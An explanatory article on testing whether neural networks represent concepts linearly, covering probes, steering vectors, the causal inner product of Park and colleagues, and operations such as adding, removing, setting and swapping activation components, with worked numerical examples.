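# Testing whether neural networks represent concepts linearly by intervening on their activations

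## Activations, concept directions and why researchers intervene

Interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Many think that a network represents a concept, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the gender of a noun, as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anyone with access to the network's weights can test this directly by pausing it partway through a computation, changing the activations and letting it continue. If a direction represents sentiment, moving the activations along it should turn a positive film review negative and leave the rest of the text mostly unchanged.

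### From activations to probabilities

Most of these experiments use transformer language models. Such a model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, at each token's position and updates it at every layer. The vector at one position and one layer is called an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. One can picture each of these activations as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a direction as a way of moving that point.

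The layers revise the vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector as a residual stream: each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

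where $h$ is the activation at one position. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Since layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, and the same goes for anything an experimenter adds. The axes themselves have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is no particular reason to expect the 17th number in the list to mean anything, and researchers look for directions instead.

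After the last layer, the model rescales the activation at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials to give probabilities. If "great" has a logit of 5 and "terrible" a logit of 3, "great" is $e^{5-3}$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "terrible", whatever the other logits are. The logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is the difference between the two logits, 2. Experimenters often measure behaviour in logit differences because these don't flatten out the way probabilities do near 0 and 1.

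An activation at layer 10 of a 32-layer model passes through 22 more layers before it becomes logits, and those layers contain many non-linear steps. Moving the activation along a straight line can therefore change the output non-linearly.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. They became famous in 2013 for an example in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" seems to work as a gender direction, which one can also add to the vectors of other words.

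Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, examined how far this method extends. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", it computes b − a + c and returns the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result, excluding a, b and c. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a published score of 75% for GloVe, a popular set of word vectors. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka trained GloVe on a corpus of five billion words and got 80.4% on the standard Google analogy test. On their own larger test, BATS, which has 99,200 questions covering 40 relations, vectors built with GloVe's original settings scored 28.5%.

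Much of the gap comes from which relations a test includes. More than half of the semantic questions in the Google test are about countries and their capitals, which are easy. A second type of word vector in the same study solved 77% of the capital questions in BATS but none of the questions that pair an animal with its shelter (fox and den). For the analogy "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", vectors of this type tended to produce "potatoes" instead of "brown". Gladkova and colleagues leave open whether a low score means that the vectors do not capture the relation well, or that they do but a fixed offset cannot retrieve it. Failed steering experiments are ambiguous in much the same way.

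Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea in the general form that most later work cites. Networks, on their account, have "features of the input" represented as "directions in activation space", where a feature is roughly a concept. If concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and have directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$, then the activation is

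$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \ldots$$

This is the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers have since split into several stronger and weaker claims. Only the step from concept strengths to activation has to be linear. The earlier computation, such as working out from the words whether a sentence is sarcastic, can be nonlinear and as complex as necessary.

Their main argument for expecting such a format is that it is easy for later layers to use. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so the next layer can pick out a concept that lies along a direction in a single step, while a concept represented non-linearly would take several. They grant that one can build non-linear representations and recover information from them, but their intuition is that these would generally be inefficient for networks. This makes linear representations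 a reasonable default, but it doesn't show that every concept has one.

The hypothesis has nonetheless become a working assumption for much of the field. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that a substantial fraction of the work they surveyed assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. Three main methods are justified this way.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses sentiment as its example. Researchers collect activations from positive and negative sentences, fit the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, and test it on sentences not used for fitting. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is then a candidate for the sentiment direction.

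Steering instead adds a multiple of a concept direction to an activation while the model runs. The third method, the sparse autoencoder, doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. They train it to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, then look at which inputs activate each direction. The set can contain far more directions than the space has dimensions, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

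### Readable and used

Probes take little compute and are often very accurate, but a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which researchers assign labels to words at random and measure how well the probe predicts them. A probe that passes this check shows that an outside observer can read the concept from the activation, but not whether the network uses the concept.

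A made-up case shows the difference. Imagine a small network that judges film reviews, and whose last activation has just two numbers. The first, $s$, is the review's sentiment. The second, $b$, is +1 for British spelling and −1 for American; it is there because the spelling was in the input and no layer removed it. The network's log-odds for "good" over "bad" are

$$3s + 0 \cdot b$$

A probe for spelling looks at $b$ and is right every time. Now raise $b$ by 1, or by 100, and let the network finish: the verdict stays exactly where it was. Raise $s$ by 1 and the log-odds go up by 3. Spelling is readable here but unused, at least for this output. (A network that also had to continue the review in matching spelling would need $b$ after all, so "used" always means used for some particular behaviour.)

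Raising $b$ or $s$ by hand is an intervention, which means changing an activation while the network runs and then letting the rest of the computation proceed as usual. Comparing the altered run with an unaltered one tests whether the network uses these values, which cannot be tested by reading activations alone.

Real networks also show this gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing a shape with over 90% accuracy. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count, the network's answer did not change.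 They tentatively suggest that the network had already moved the count to the separate position from which it answers.

In the middle layers, the mismatch was reversed. Probes predicted the count rather poorly from activations at the shape patches, but moving one of these activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Both images contained that shape, so its activation must have carried information about the rest of the scene. A poor probe score therefore does not prove that an activation is irrelevant to the answer.

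The best-known early test of this kind for language models is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They removed the information that a probe had found and measured how much worse the model did at its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

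*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) provides a starker case, using six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, at eight stages of training each. In all 48 combinations of size and stage, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation. In 43 combinations, the effect on the answer was no larger than chance would explain, judging by random directions of the same length. In four of the other five, all early in training, the effect was the opposite of the one intended.

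It is unsurprising that steering failed early in training, when the largest model's own output barely carried the answer (0.524 on the same scale) and there was little behaviour to steer. But by the end of training its output had reached 0.909, and steering still did nothing. This does not show that the model ignores the variable altogether, because Xun intervened at only one layer and along one direction, the best one for reading, and later layers may well take the same information from a different direction or place. As Xun argues, the experiment undermines the assumption that a direction good for reading a variable is also good for writing it.

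### A steering experiment on sentiment

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as choosing a concept, computing a vector for it, and adding that vector to the activations at chosen layers while the model generates text. In a simpler forerunner from 2017, researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked sentiment, and they could make the generated text positive or negative by fixing that unit's value.

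Researchers disagree about how reliable steering is. Ostermann and colleagues judge that it works robustly across many concepts and models, whereas Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes it as often brittle and unreliable. Both may be right, because published successes tend to involve concepts for which someone had already found a working direction.

Sentiment is one of those concepts. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran very short film reviews through GPT-2, a small language model, and recorded the activations at the adjectives. The reviews came from a template in which only an adjective and a verb changed, such as from "incredible" and "enjoyed" to "horrible" and "hated". Their simplest method for finding a sentiment direction was to subtract the average activation for the negative adjectives from the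 average for the positive ones. Four other methods gave broadly similar directions.

The researchers then had GPT-2 continue the opening of an enthusiastic review, which broke off after "I thought the movie was just very". Without intervention, a model would be expected to continue in the same tone. While GPT-2 wrote, they added a negative multiple of the sentiment direction to its activations at the first layer, leaving the prompt and the model's weights unchanged. They repeated this with larger and larger multiples, and the continuations became more and more negative while staying reasonably coherent.

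Tigges and colleagues were wary of relying on this result alone, because a large enough push may produce activations unlike any that the network computes for ordinary text. The smoothness of the transition reassured them somewhat, and a gentler test on a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, reassured them more. They ran pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment through the model and replaced only the part of one review's activation that lay along the sentiment direction with the same part from the other. With their best direction, this reversed the model's classification of every template review. It also reversed 53.5% of classifications on real one-sentence reviews, which had not been used to find the direction. A random direction reversed 0.6%.

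The network therefore uses this direction even for text quite unlike the template. But its classification of nearly half of the real reviews did not change. Tigges and colleagues suggest several reasons why their account of sentiment is incomplete: they may have missed some of the components involved, later parts of the network may compensate for the change, and the single direction may be a blend of several more specific ones. Only the last reason concerns how the network represents sentiment. The other two concern what the rest of the network does, and could hold even if the network represented sentiment along exactly one direction.

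## What "linear" can mean and what each meaning predicts

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims. Some are about how many concepts have directions, some about how concepts combine inside an activation, and some about what happens to the output when an experimenter adds a direction. These claims differ a lot in how much they predict about interventions, so whether the sentiment direction's mixed success on real reviews counts against the hypothesis depends on the version.

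### Some concepts or all of them

The claim that networks represent features as directions can be about all features or only some. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which "some or many" of the features a network uses have their own direction, from a strong version, in which "all (or the vast majority of)" them do. Smith thought that considerable evidence supported the weak version and that the strong one was much more speculative.

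Smith revised both judgements in later comments on the post. Smith granted that the evidence for the weak claim shows that one can often find uncontroversial examples of linear directions, which is a bit less than the original wording suggested. Smith also said that "is wrong" would have been better than "could be wrong" in the post's title, which was about the strong feature hypothesis. That hypothesis adds to the strong claim that each direction stands for one concept that people can interpret. Smith thinks the strong claim on its own is easier to defend, but remains sceptical of it.

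The bracketed words "or the vast majority" affect how the claim can be tested. Lee and colleagues state the strong claim without them, so one confirmed exception refutes it, and they list several, such as the circular layout of the days of the week. If the words are included, a few exceptions don't refute the claim, but testing it requires a way to count features.

Smith also borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that could explain why steering sometimes fails. A system can follow a rule that no part of it represents. A chess program might always move its knights correctly because many small heuristics work together, with no variable that encodes how knights move. If a network's knowledge of a concept is only tacit in this way, there may be no vector that steers it. That would count against the strong claim, but it wouldn't show that the network stores the concept along a curve.

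### Adding and scaling

Other versions concern the format of an activation. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) defines the hypothesis in terms of a weighted sum of concept directions, as Elhage and colleagues did earlier. But *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) points out that the hypothesis has historically combined two claims.

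Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, took up the point in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and agreed that the original definition had run together two things: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah would keep the word "linear" for the mathematical property, which has two parts:

- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation is the sum of what each contributes.
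- Intensity as scaling: when a feature is more strongly present, its contribution gets longer and keeps its direction.

Neither part limits a feature to one dimension. A feature could fill a plane, with its possible values arranged around a circle. The direction from the centre would then give the value, and the distance from the centre would give the intensity. An experimenter could still add the vector for one value or train a probe to detect it. Olah concludes that successful probes and steering vectors are evidence for adding and scaling, but don't show that features are one-dimensional. However, an experimenter could not step through all the values of such a feature in turn by pushing along a single direction.

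Olah considers the mathematical property, that features add and scale, much more fundamental than one-dimensionality. If some features turn out to have several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, but if features don't add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board". The mathematical property makes a fairly specific prediction about interventions: a given vector should mean the same thing regardless of its length or what else the activation contains.

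Olah's two criteria for linearity do not guarantee that a later layer can read the features cleanly. He considered adding readability as a third criterion but left the question open. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats readability as a separate part of the hypothesis, called linear accessibility.

A small example shows how the two come apart. Put three concepts into a space of only two dimensions, with directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a concept by taking the inner product of its direction with the activation, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The inner product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so if the concepts have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the reading for the first is

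$$x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3$$

The activation is exactly a weighted sum, yet the other two concepts affect the reading. Shifting the activation by one unit along the first direction raises the reading for the first concept by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5 each. An experimenter would record off-target effects even though the features add and scale exactly as they should. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps can be far smaller, but the activations may also represent far more concepts. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if every feature must be linearly readable.

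### Straight lines at the final layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three ideas in use under the same name:

- Subspace: pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ along one direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept's probability from the activation.
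- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They made these ideas exact for the last step of a language model, where the mathematics is simple. Write $\lambda$ for the activation at the final position after the last rescaling, and $\gamma(y)$ for the output vector of word $y$, meaning the numbers by which the model multiplies $\lambda$ to get that word's logit. The logit is the inner product $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$, so the log-odds of two words $a$ and $b$ are

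$$\log \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(a) - \gamma(b)\big)$$

Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation gives

$$\log \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(a) - \gamma(b)\big) + \alpha \, v \cdot \big(\gamma(a) - \gamma(b)\big)$$

So the log-odds change linearly with the shift size $\alpha$, and the slope is the inner product of $v$ with the difference between the two output vectors.

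Suppose the model is about to write "king", the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are −3, and each unit of shift raises them by 2. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "queen" rises from 0.05 to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95 after one, two and three units. The middle step adds 0.46, and the steps on either side add 0.22 each. Linearity therefore predicts an S-shaped probability curve here, with flat ends that come from the softmax. This matters when reading measured response curves, because many of them show probabilities.

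With more than two candidates, a candidate's probability can rise and then fall as the shift grows. This happens to "queen" if "king", "queen" and "woman" start with logits of 3, 0 and −3, and each unit of shift adds 0, 2 and 3 to them.

| Shift size | Log-odds of "queen" over "king" | Probability of "queen", two candidates | Probability of "queen", with "woman" as a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
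| 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

In the last column, "queen" rises and then falls, even though every log-odds in the example follows a straight line. Park and colleagues saw something similar when they steered LLaMA-2, an open language model, from male to female on the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". At the two largest shifts, "woman" was the most likely next word and "queen" was second.

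The formula also predicts that the same shift changes the log-odds of a given pair of words by the same amount on every input, because the slope doesn't contain $\lambda$. It predicts too that if an experimenter adds two vectors at once, their effects on the log-odds add.

However, nothing in the derivation requires $v$ to stand for anything. A random vector also produces perfectly straight lines, with the same slope on every input. Straightness at this point in the network is a fact about the softmax, and it is no evidence that the model represents a concept linearly. The informative part is which log-odds move and which stay put. (The shift also has to come after the last rescaling. That step roughly divides the activation by its length, so if one adds $\alpha v$ before it, a very large shift just leaves the activation pointing along $v$, and the log-odds level off.)

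### Reading with one vector and steering with another

The subspace version holds if there is a vector $m$ such that $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ and all similar differences are positive multiples of $m$. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then a positive multiple of $\lambda \cdot m$, so the same $m$ also measures the concept. Park and colleagues call $m$ an ideal probe because, unlike a probe trained on examples, a vector built from word pairs would not mix language into its gender direction if the French examples were more often about men.

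For steering, the paper compares contexts instead of output words. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," should lead to different odds for male and female words but the same odds for everything that can vary independently of gender. If the activations for all such pairs differ along a single vector $v$, then adding $v$ raises the odds of the concept without changing the odds of the independent concepts. Two concepts are independent in this sense, which the paper calls "causally separable", if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't, since a word can't be in both French and Russian.

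The vectors $m$ and $v$ are generally different. Suppose the final activation has just two numbers. The log-odds of female over male words equal the first number, so $m_\text{gender} = (1, 0)$, and the log-odds of capitalised over lower-case words equal the sum of both, so $m_\text{capital} = (1, 1)$. Adding $m_\text{gender}$ to the activation raises both log-odds by 1. Adding $(1, -1)$ raises the gender log-odds by 1 and leaves the capitalisation log-odds unchanged, so it is the right vector for steering gender, even though $(1, 0)$ is the right one for reading it. This mismatch is one possible reason why Xun's probe directions read so well but steered so badly, although Xun did not intervene at the final layer.

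A different way of measuring angles joins the two vectors. The ordinary inner product has no special claim here, because one could stretch or shear all the output vectors, make the opposite change to the activations, and get the same probabilities. Park and colleagues therefore look for what they call a causal inner product, one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Such an inner product amounts to a matrix $M$, with $m_1^\top M m_2 = 0$ for separable concepts, and multiplying by $M$ turns each reading vector into its steering vector. In the example,

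$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

takes (1, 0) to (1, −1), as it should, and takes (1, 1) to (0, 1), which changes capitalisation without touching gender.

For a real model, they estimate $M$ as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which describes how the numbers in those vectors vary together across the vocabulary. This estimate assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept (say, that the word is French) reveals almost nothing about a separable one (whether it refers to a woman). The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension in $M$. They set all of these to 1 and say they have no principle for the choice.

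"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the result on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, 22 of them from the BATS analogy test. For 26 of these, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". The interventions used 15 prompts for which the model's top prediction was "king", and increased the size of the shift from 0 to 0.4. Adding the male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and hardly changed those of "King" over "king", while adding the French-to-Spanish vector changed neither.

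The lines that stay flat are weaker evidence than they appear. Under this construction, the effect of a gender shift on capitalisation is the causal inner product of the two directions, so a flat line and a pair of perpendicular directions are nearly the same finding. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found such perpendicular directions almost everywhere, even where they should not occur. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by the inverse covariance brings them even closer to perpendicular. However, Park and colleagues do report clearly larger inner products within groups of related concepts, such as verb forms, so their measure captures some meaning. The evidence would be more convincing if the lines also moved when the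 concepts were not separable.

It is also unclear how much the causal inner product matters. In LLaMA-2 the ordinary inner product worked surprisingly well, but in the newer Gemma-2B it did not capture meaning and the causal one did. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang et al., 2024) offers an explanation for why the ordinary one sometimes works. In the paper's mathematical model, training by gradient descent tends to make independent concepts almost perpendicular in the ordinary sense, although the training objective alone doesn't require it.

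All of this concerns concepts with two opposite values. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by Park and other researchers, extends it to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word is about an animal, by giving each one a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. Other definitions are weaker. One condition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that adding a multiple of an attribute's direction makes the attribute more probable, and not that the probability follows a particular curve.

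### Why the derivation stops before the middle layers

Researchers do most of their steering in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which sentiment, political perspective and other concepts were easiest to steer there, including one on a 28-layer model where the 15th layer worked best. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover these middle layers, and the argument of Jiang and colleagues doesn't either. Both assume that the vector goes straight into the softmax, whereas a middle activation passes through more non-linear layers first.

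Write $F(h)$ for the log-odds that the rest of the network computes from a middle activation $h$. For a small shift,

$$F(h + \alpha v) \approx F(h) + \alpha \, v \cdot \nabla F(h)$$

where $\nabla F(h)$, the gradient, collects how fast the log-odds change along each axis. This holds for any direction in any smooth function, so a short straight stretch near zero doesn't support linearity. The gradient also depends on $h$, which means that the slope can differ from one input to the next. For larger shifts the approximation fails and the curve may take almost any shape.

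None of this needs a non-linear representation. Imagine that a network stores the strength $s$ of a concept exactly along one direction, and that later layers compute the log-odds

$$-3 + 4\max(0,\, s - 1)$$

If an input starts at $s = 0$, shifts of 1, 2 and 3 give log-odds of −3, 1 and 5, so the first unit has no effect and each later unit adds 4. An input that starts at $s = 1$ responds to the first unit. If the later layers use the sum $s + t$ of two concepts in place of $s$, then starting from zero, raising either concept alone by 1 leaves the log-odds unchanged, while raising both by 1 adds 4. The response is therefore nonlinear, it varies between inputs, and the effects of the two shifts don't add, even though both concepts have perfectly linear representations.

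If a concept is linear in the middle of the network, meaning that it adds and scales, the shifted activation should match the one the network would have computed had the concept been different and everything else the same. The later layers, however non-linear, should then process the two alike. A researcher can therefore compare the steered run with a run on text edited to change only that concept, which is a better test than checking whether the curve is straight.

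Lee and colleagues show that one connection between the definitions still holds in any layer. If a concept's value is its reading $h \cdot v$, then adding $\alpha v$ raises that reading by $\alpha$ times the squared length of $v$. But the reading is a number the researcher computes at that layer, and the network might not use it.

The theory favours linear structure at the last layer, but in experiments the clearest linear results come from the middle layers, and most of the reported non-linear representations come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

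### The predictions side by side

The table lists what each version predicts. "No prediction" means that the version is compatible with any result.

| Version | Larger shift | Other concepts | Other inputs | Two shifts together | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claim | No prediction for any given concept | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No result about a single concept |
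| Strong claim, one direction per concept | Some direction controls each concept the network uses | No prediction | The concept keeps its direction | No prediction | A concept that the network uses but no single direction controls |
| Adding and scaling | The feature becomes more intense and keeps its meaning | Their strengths stay the same, though readings change if directions overlap | The same vector contributes the same thing | The contributions to the activation add | A vector whose meaning changes with its length or with the other features present |
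| Subspace | No prediction | No prediction | All pairs that differ in the concept share a direction | No prediction | Paired differences that align no better than random ones |
| Measurement | The reading rises in proportion; no prediction for behaviour | No prediction | One linear readout works throughout | The readings add | A concept that only a non-linear readout can recover |
| Intervention, final layer | Log-odds follow a straight line and two-way probabilities an S-curve | Log-odds of separable concepts stay constant | Same slope for the same pair of words | The effects on log-odds add | Separable concepts that move, or a target that doesn't |
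| Intervention, middle layer | The concept changes in the intended direction, with no fixed curve | Behaviour that depends on them stays the same | Same direction of change, in varying amounts | No fixed rule for the output | A target that doesn't move, or other concepts that do, once other causes are excluded |

The last row is the relevant one for most published steering experiments, and its final condition is hard to meet. An experimenter who sees no effect, or the wrong one, has to rule out a badly chosen direction, a later layer that does not use the change or cancels it, and an off-distribution activation before attributing the result to the representation.

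### A claim that an experiment could refute

Lee and colleagues' main complaint is about the weak claim in the first row of the table. They find that most papers that mention the hypothesis rely on this claim, which no counterexample can refute. If a concept has no direction, a defender can answer, as Lee and colleagues put it, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" A positive result for one concept also doesn't guarantee the same result for another, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

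Even the name of a concept can mislead. Park and colleagues studied gender with pairs like "king" and "queen", while researchers at Anthropic studied gender bias with sentences that begin "I asked the nurse a question, and". These may well be different features. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. Someone who had tested only for black and white could have reported a non-linear representation.

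Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the hypothesis true?" isn't a well-defined question. A testable version has to fix the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. It also has to say whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use, and their proposed definition treats the two separately. Write $h(x)$ for the activation at the chosen place on input $x$, and $y(x)$ for the true value of the feature. The network represents the feature linearly there if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

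$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs, $\ell$ is a chosen measure of error, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable average error. If $\ell$ counts wrong classifications, the condition is that a linear probe correctly classifies at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the inputs.

To test whether a network uses a representation, the experimenter specifies an intervention in advance. The network uses the representation if replacing $h(x)$ with its altered version changes the output as a real change in the feature would. One such intervention is adding a concept direction. Another is a subspace swap, which Tigges and colleagues performed between pairs of reviews and which can also cover several dimensions at once.

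This is an improvement because a claim in this form can fail. However, the condition for use doesn't require the intervention to act along the direction that the probe found, so a network could satisfy both parts with two separate copies of the same information, one that the probe reads and another that the network uses. The condition also doesn't require the intervention to be linear. A researcher who wants to show that the network uses a concept linearly has to add both requirements.

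### One name for several mathematical objects

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that fixing the setting is still not enough, because researchers also mean different kinds of mathematical object by "direction". Their test is to ask what happens to the object when one describes the same activations in new coordinates. Take a new description $h' = Ah + t$, where the matrix $A$ can rotate, stretch or shear the space without collapsing it and $t$ moves the origin. They distinguish four versions of the hypothesis:

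- Displacement: the concept is a difference between activations, like a steering vector. It becomes $Av$, and the move of the origin cancels out.
- Decoding: the concept is a set of probe weights $w$. To keep giving the same readings, the weights have to become $A^{-\top}w$, the inverse transpose of $A$ times $w$.
- Superposition: the activation is a weighted sum of directions. The directions change like displacements and the weights stay as they are.
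- Subspace: the concept is a line, a plane or something larger, and $A$ takes it to another of the same dimension.

Displacements and probe weights change in opposite ways when the coordinates change, though they are easy to confuse because both are lists of, say, 4,096 numbers. If the steering vector and the probe weights are both (1, 1), stretching the first axis by a factor of 2 turns the steering vector into (2, 1) and the weights into (0.5, 1). Their inner product is still 2, so steering changes the probe's output by the same amount as before. But the two vectors, which used to point the same way, are now about 37 degrees apart. Yao and colleagues prove that no general rule for turning probe weights into steering vectors respects all such changes of coordinates. The conversion also requires an inner product, and the causal inner product is one candidate.

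A group here is a collection of transformations that one can chain together and undo, and its action is what they do to the object. Choosing a group means deciding which changes count as redescriptions of the same object. If every $A$ and $t$ is allowed, one can still say that points lie on a line or that a subspace has two dimensions, but angles have no meaning. If only rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and moves of the origin are allowed, angles become meaningful. If rescaling is also excluded, lengths become meaningful too. They argue that a complete claim specifies the group, the kind of object, the procedure that produced it and the property it is claimed to have.

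An attention layer compares positions by taking inner products between query and key vectors. In the standard design, one can stretch all the queries along one direction and shrink all the keys along it by the same factor without changing what the model does. This changes the angles between keys, so those angles can't be a property of the model's behaviour. The change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

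Yao and colleagues' main example is a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who subtracted average activations to get a single vector. The vector's length mattered when they added it to activations, but only its direction mattered when they removed the part of each activation that lay along it. Both interventions changed the model's behaviour, and the study presents them together as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues don't dispute either result, but they argue that this conclusion is stronger than either intervention supports, because the same list of numbers served as two kinds of object.

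Yao and colleagues accept that angles and lengths are facts about the particular network that training produces, but they argue that these facts can be claimed only for that network until someone shows that they hold across training runs.

For interventions, this mostly affects how to interpret shift size. Some researchers scale their steering vectors for different behaviours to a common length, while others keep the length that the subtraction gave, so a shift size of 4 can mean quite different things in two studies. Within one study, the same vector is usually a smaller push relative to the activations in later layers, because activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer.

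## Ways of shifting an activation and the controls they need

Researchers can change an activation by adding a vector to it, removing its component along a direction, setting that component to a chosen value, or swapping it with the same component from another input. Each operation tests a somewhat different claim. The result also depends on how they found the direction, where they intervened and what they compared the effect with.

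### Four operations on one direction

Let $v$ be a concept direction scaled to length 1. The inner product $v \cdot h$ is the component of the activation $h$ along $v$. The table applies each operation to a made-up activation, $h = (2, 1)$, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the component starts at 2.

| Operation | New activation | Setting in the example | Result | New component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | $h + \alpha v$ | $\alpha = 1$ | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |
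| Remove | $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ | none | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Set | $h + (c - v \cdot h)\,v$ | $c = 5$ | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Swap | $h + (v \cdot h_\text{source} - v \cdot h)\,v$ | source component −1 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |

Adding a fixed vector makes the same change to every input's activation, whatever its starting value. This tests the intervention version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a suitable vector changes the concept and little else. Repeating the addition with several shift sizes and varied inputs also tests whether features add and scale.

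Removing the component along $v$ tests whether the network needs it. If the behaviour breaks, something along $v$ mattered, but a larger component doesn't necessarily mean more of the concept. The behaviour may also survive because the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere. Removal sets the component to zero, which is not always a neutral value. If ordinary activations have components between 8 and 12, zero is far outside that range, and setting the component to the average, 10, would disturb the activations less.

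Setting an activation's component along the concept direction to a fixed value leads to a more precise prediction than adding to it. If the component alone determines how strongly the concept is present, inputs that started with different components should end up with the same concept strength. This tests both the measurement version of the linear hypothesis and whether the network uses the measured quantity.

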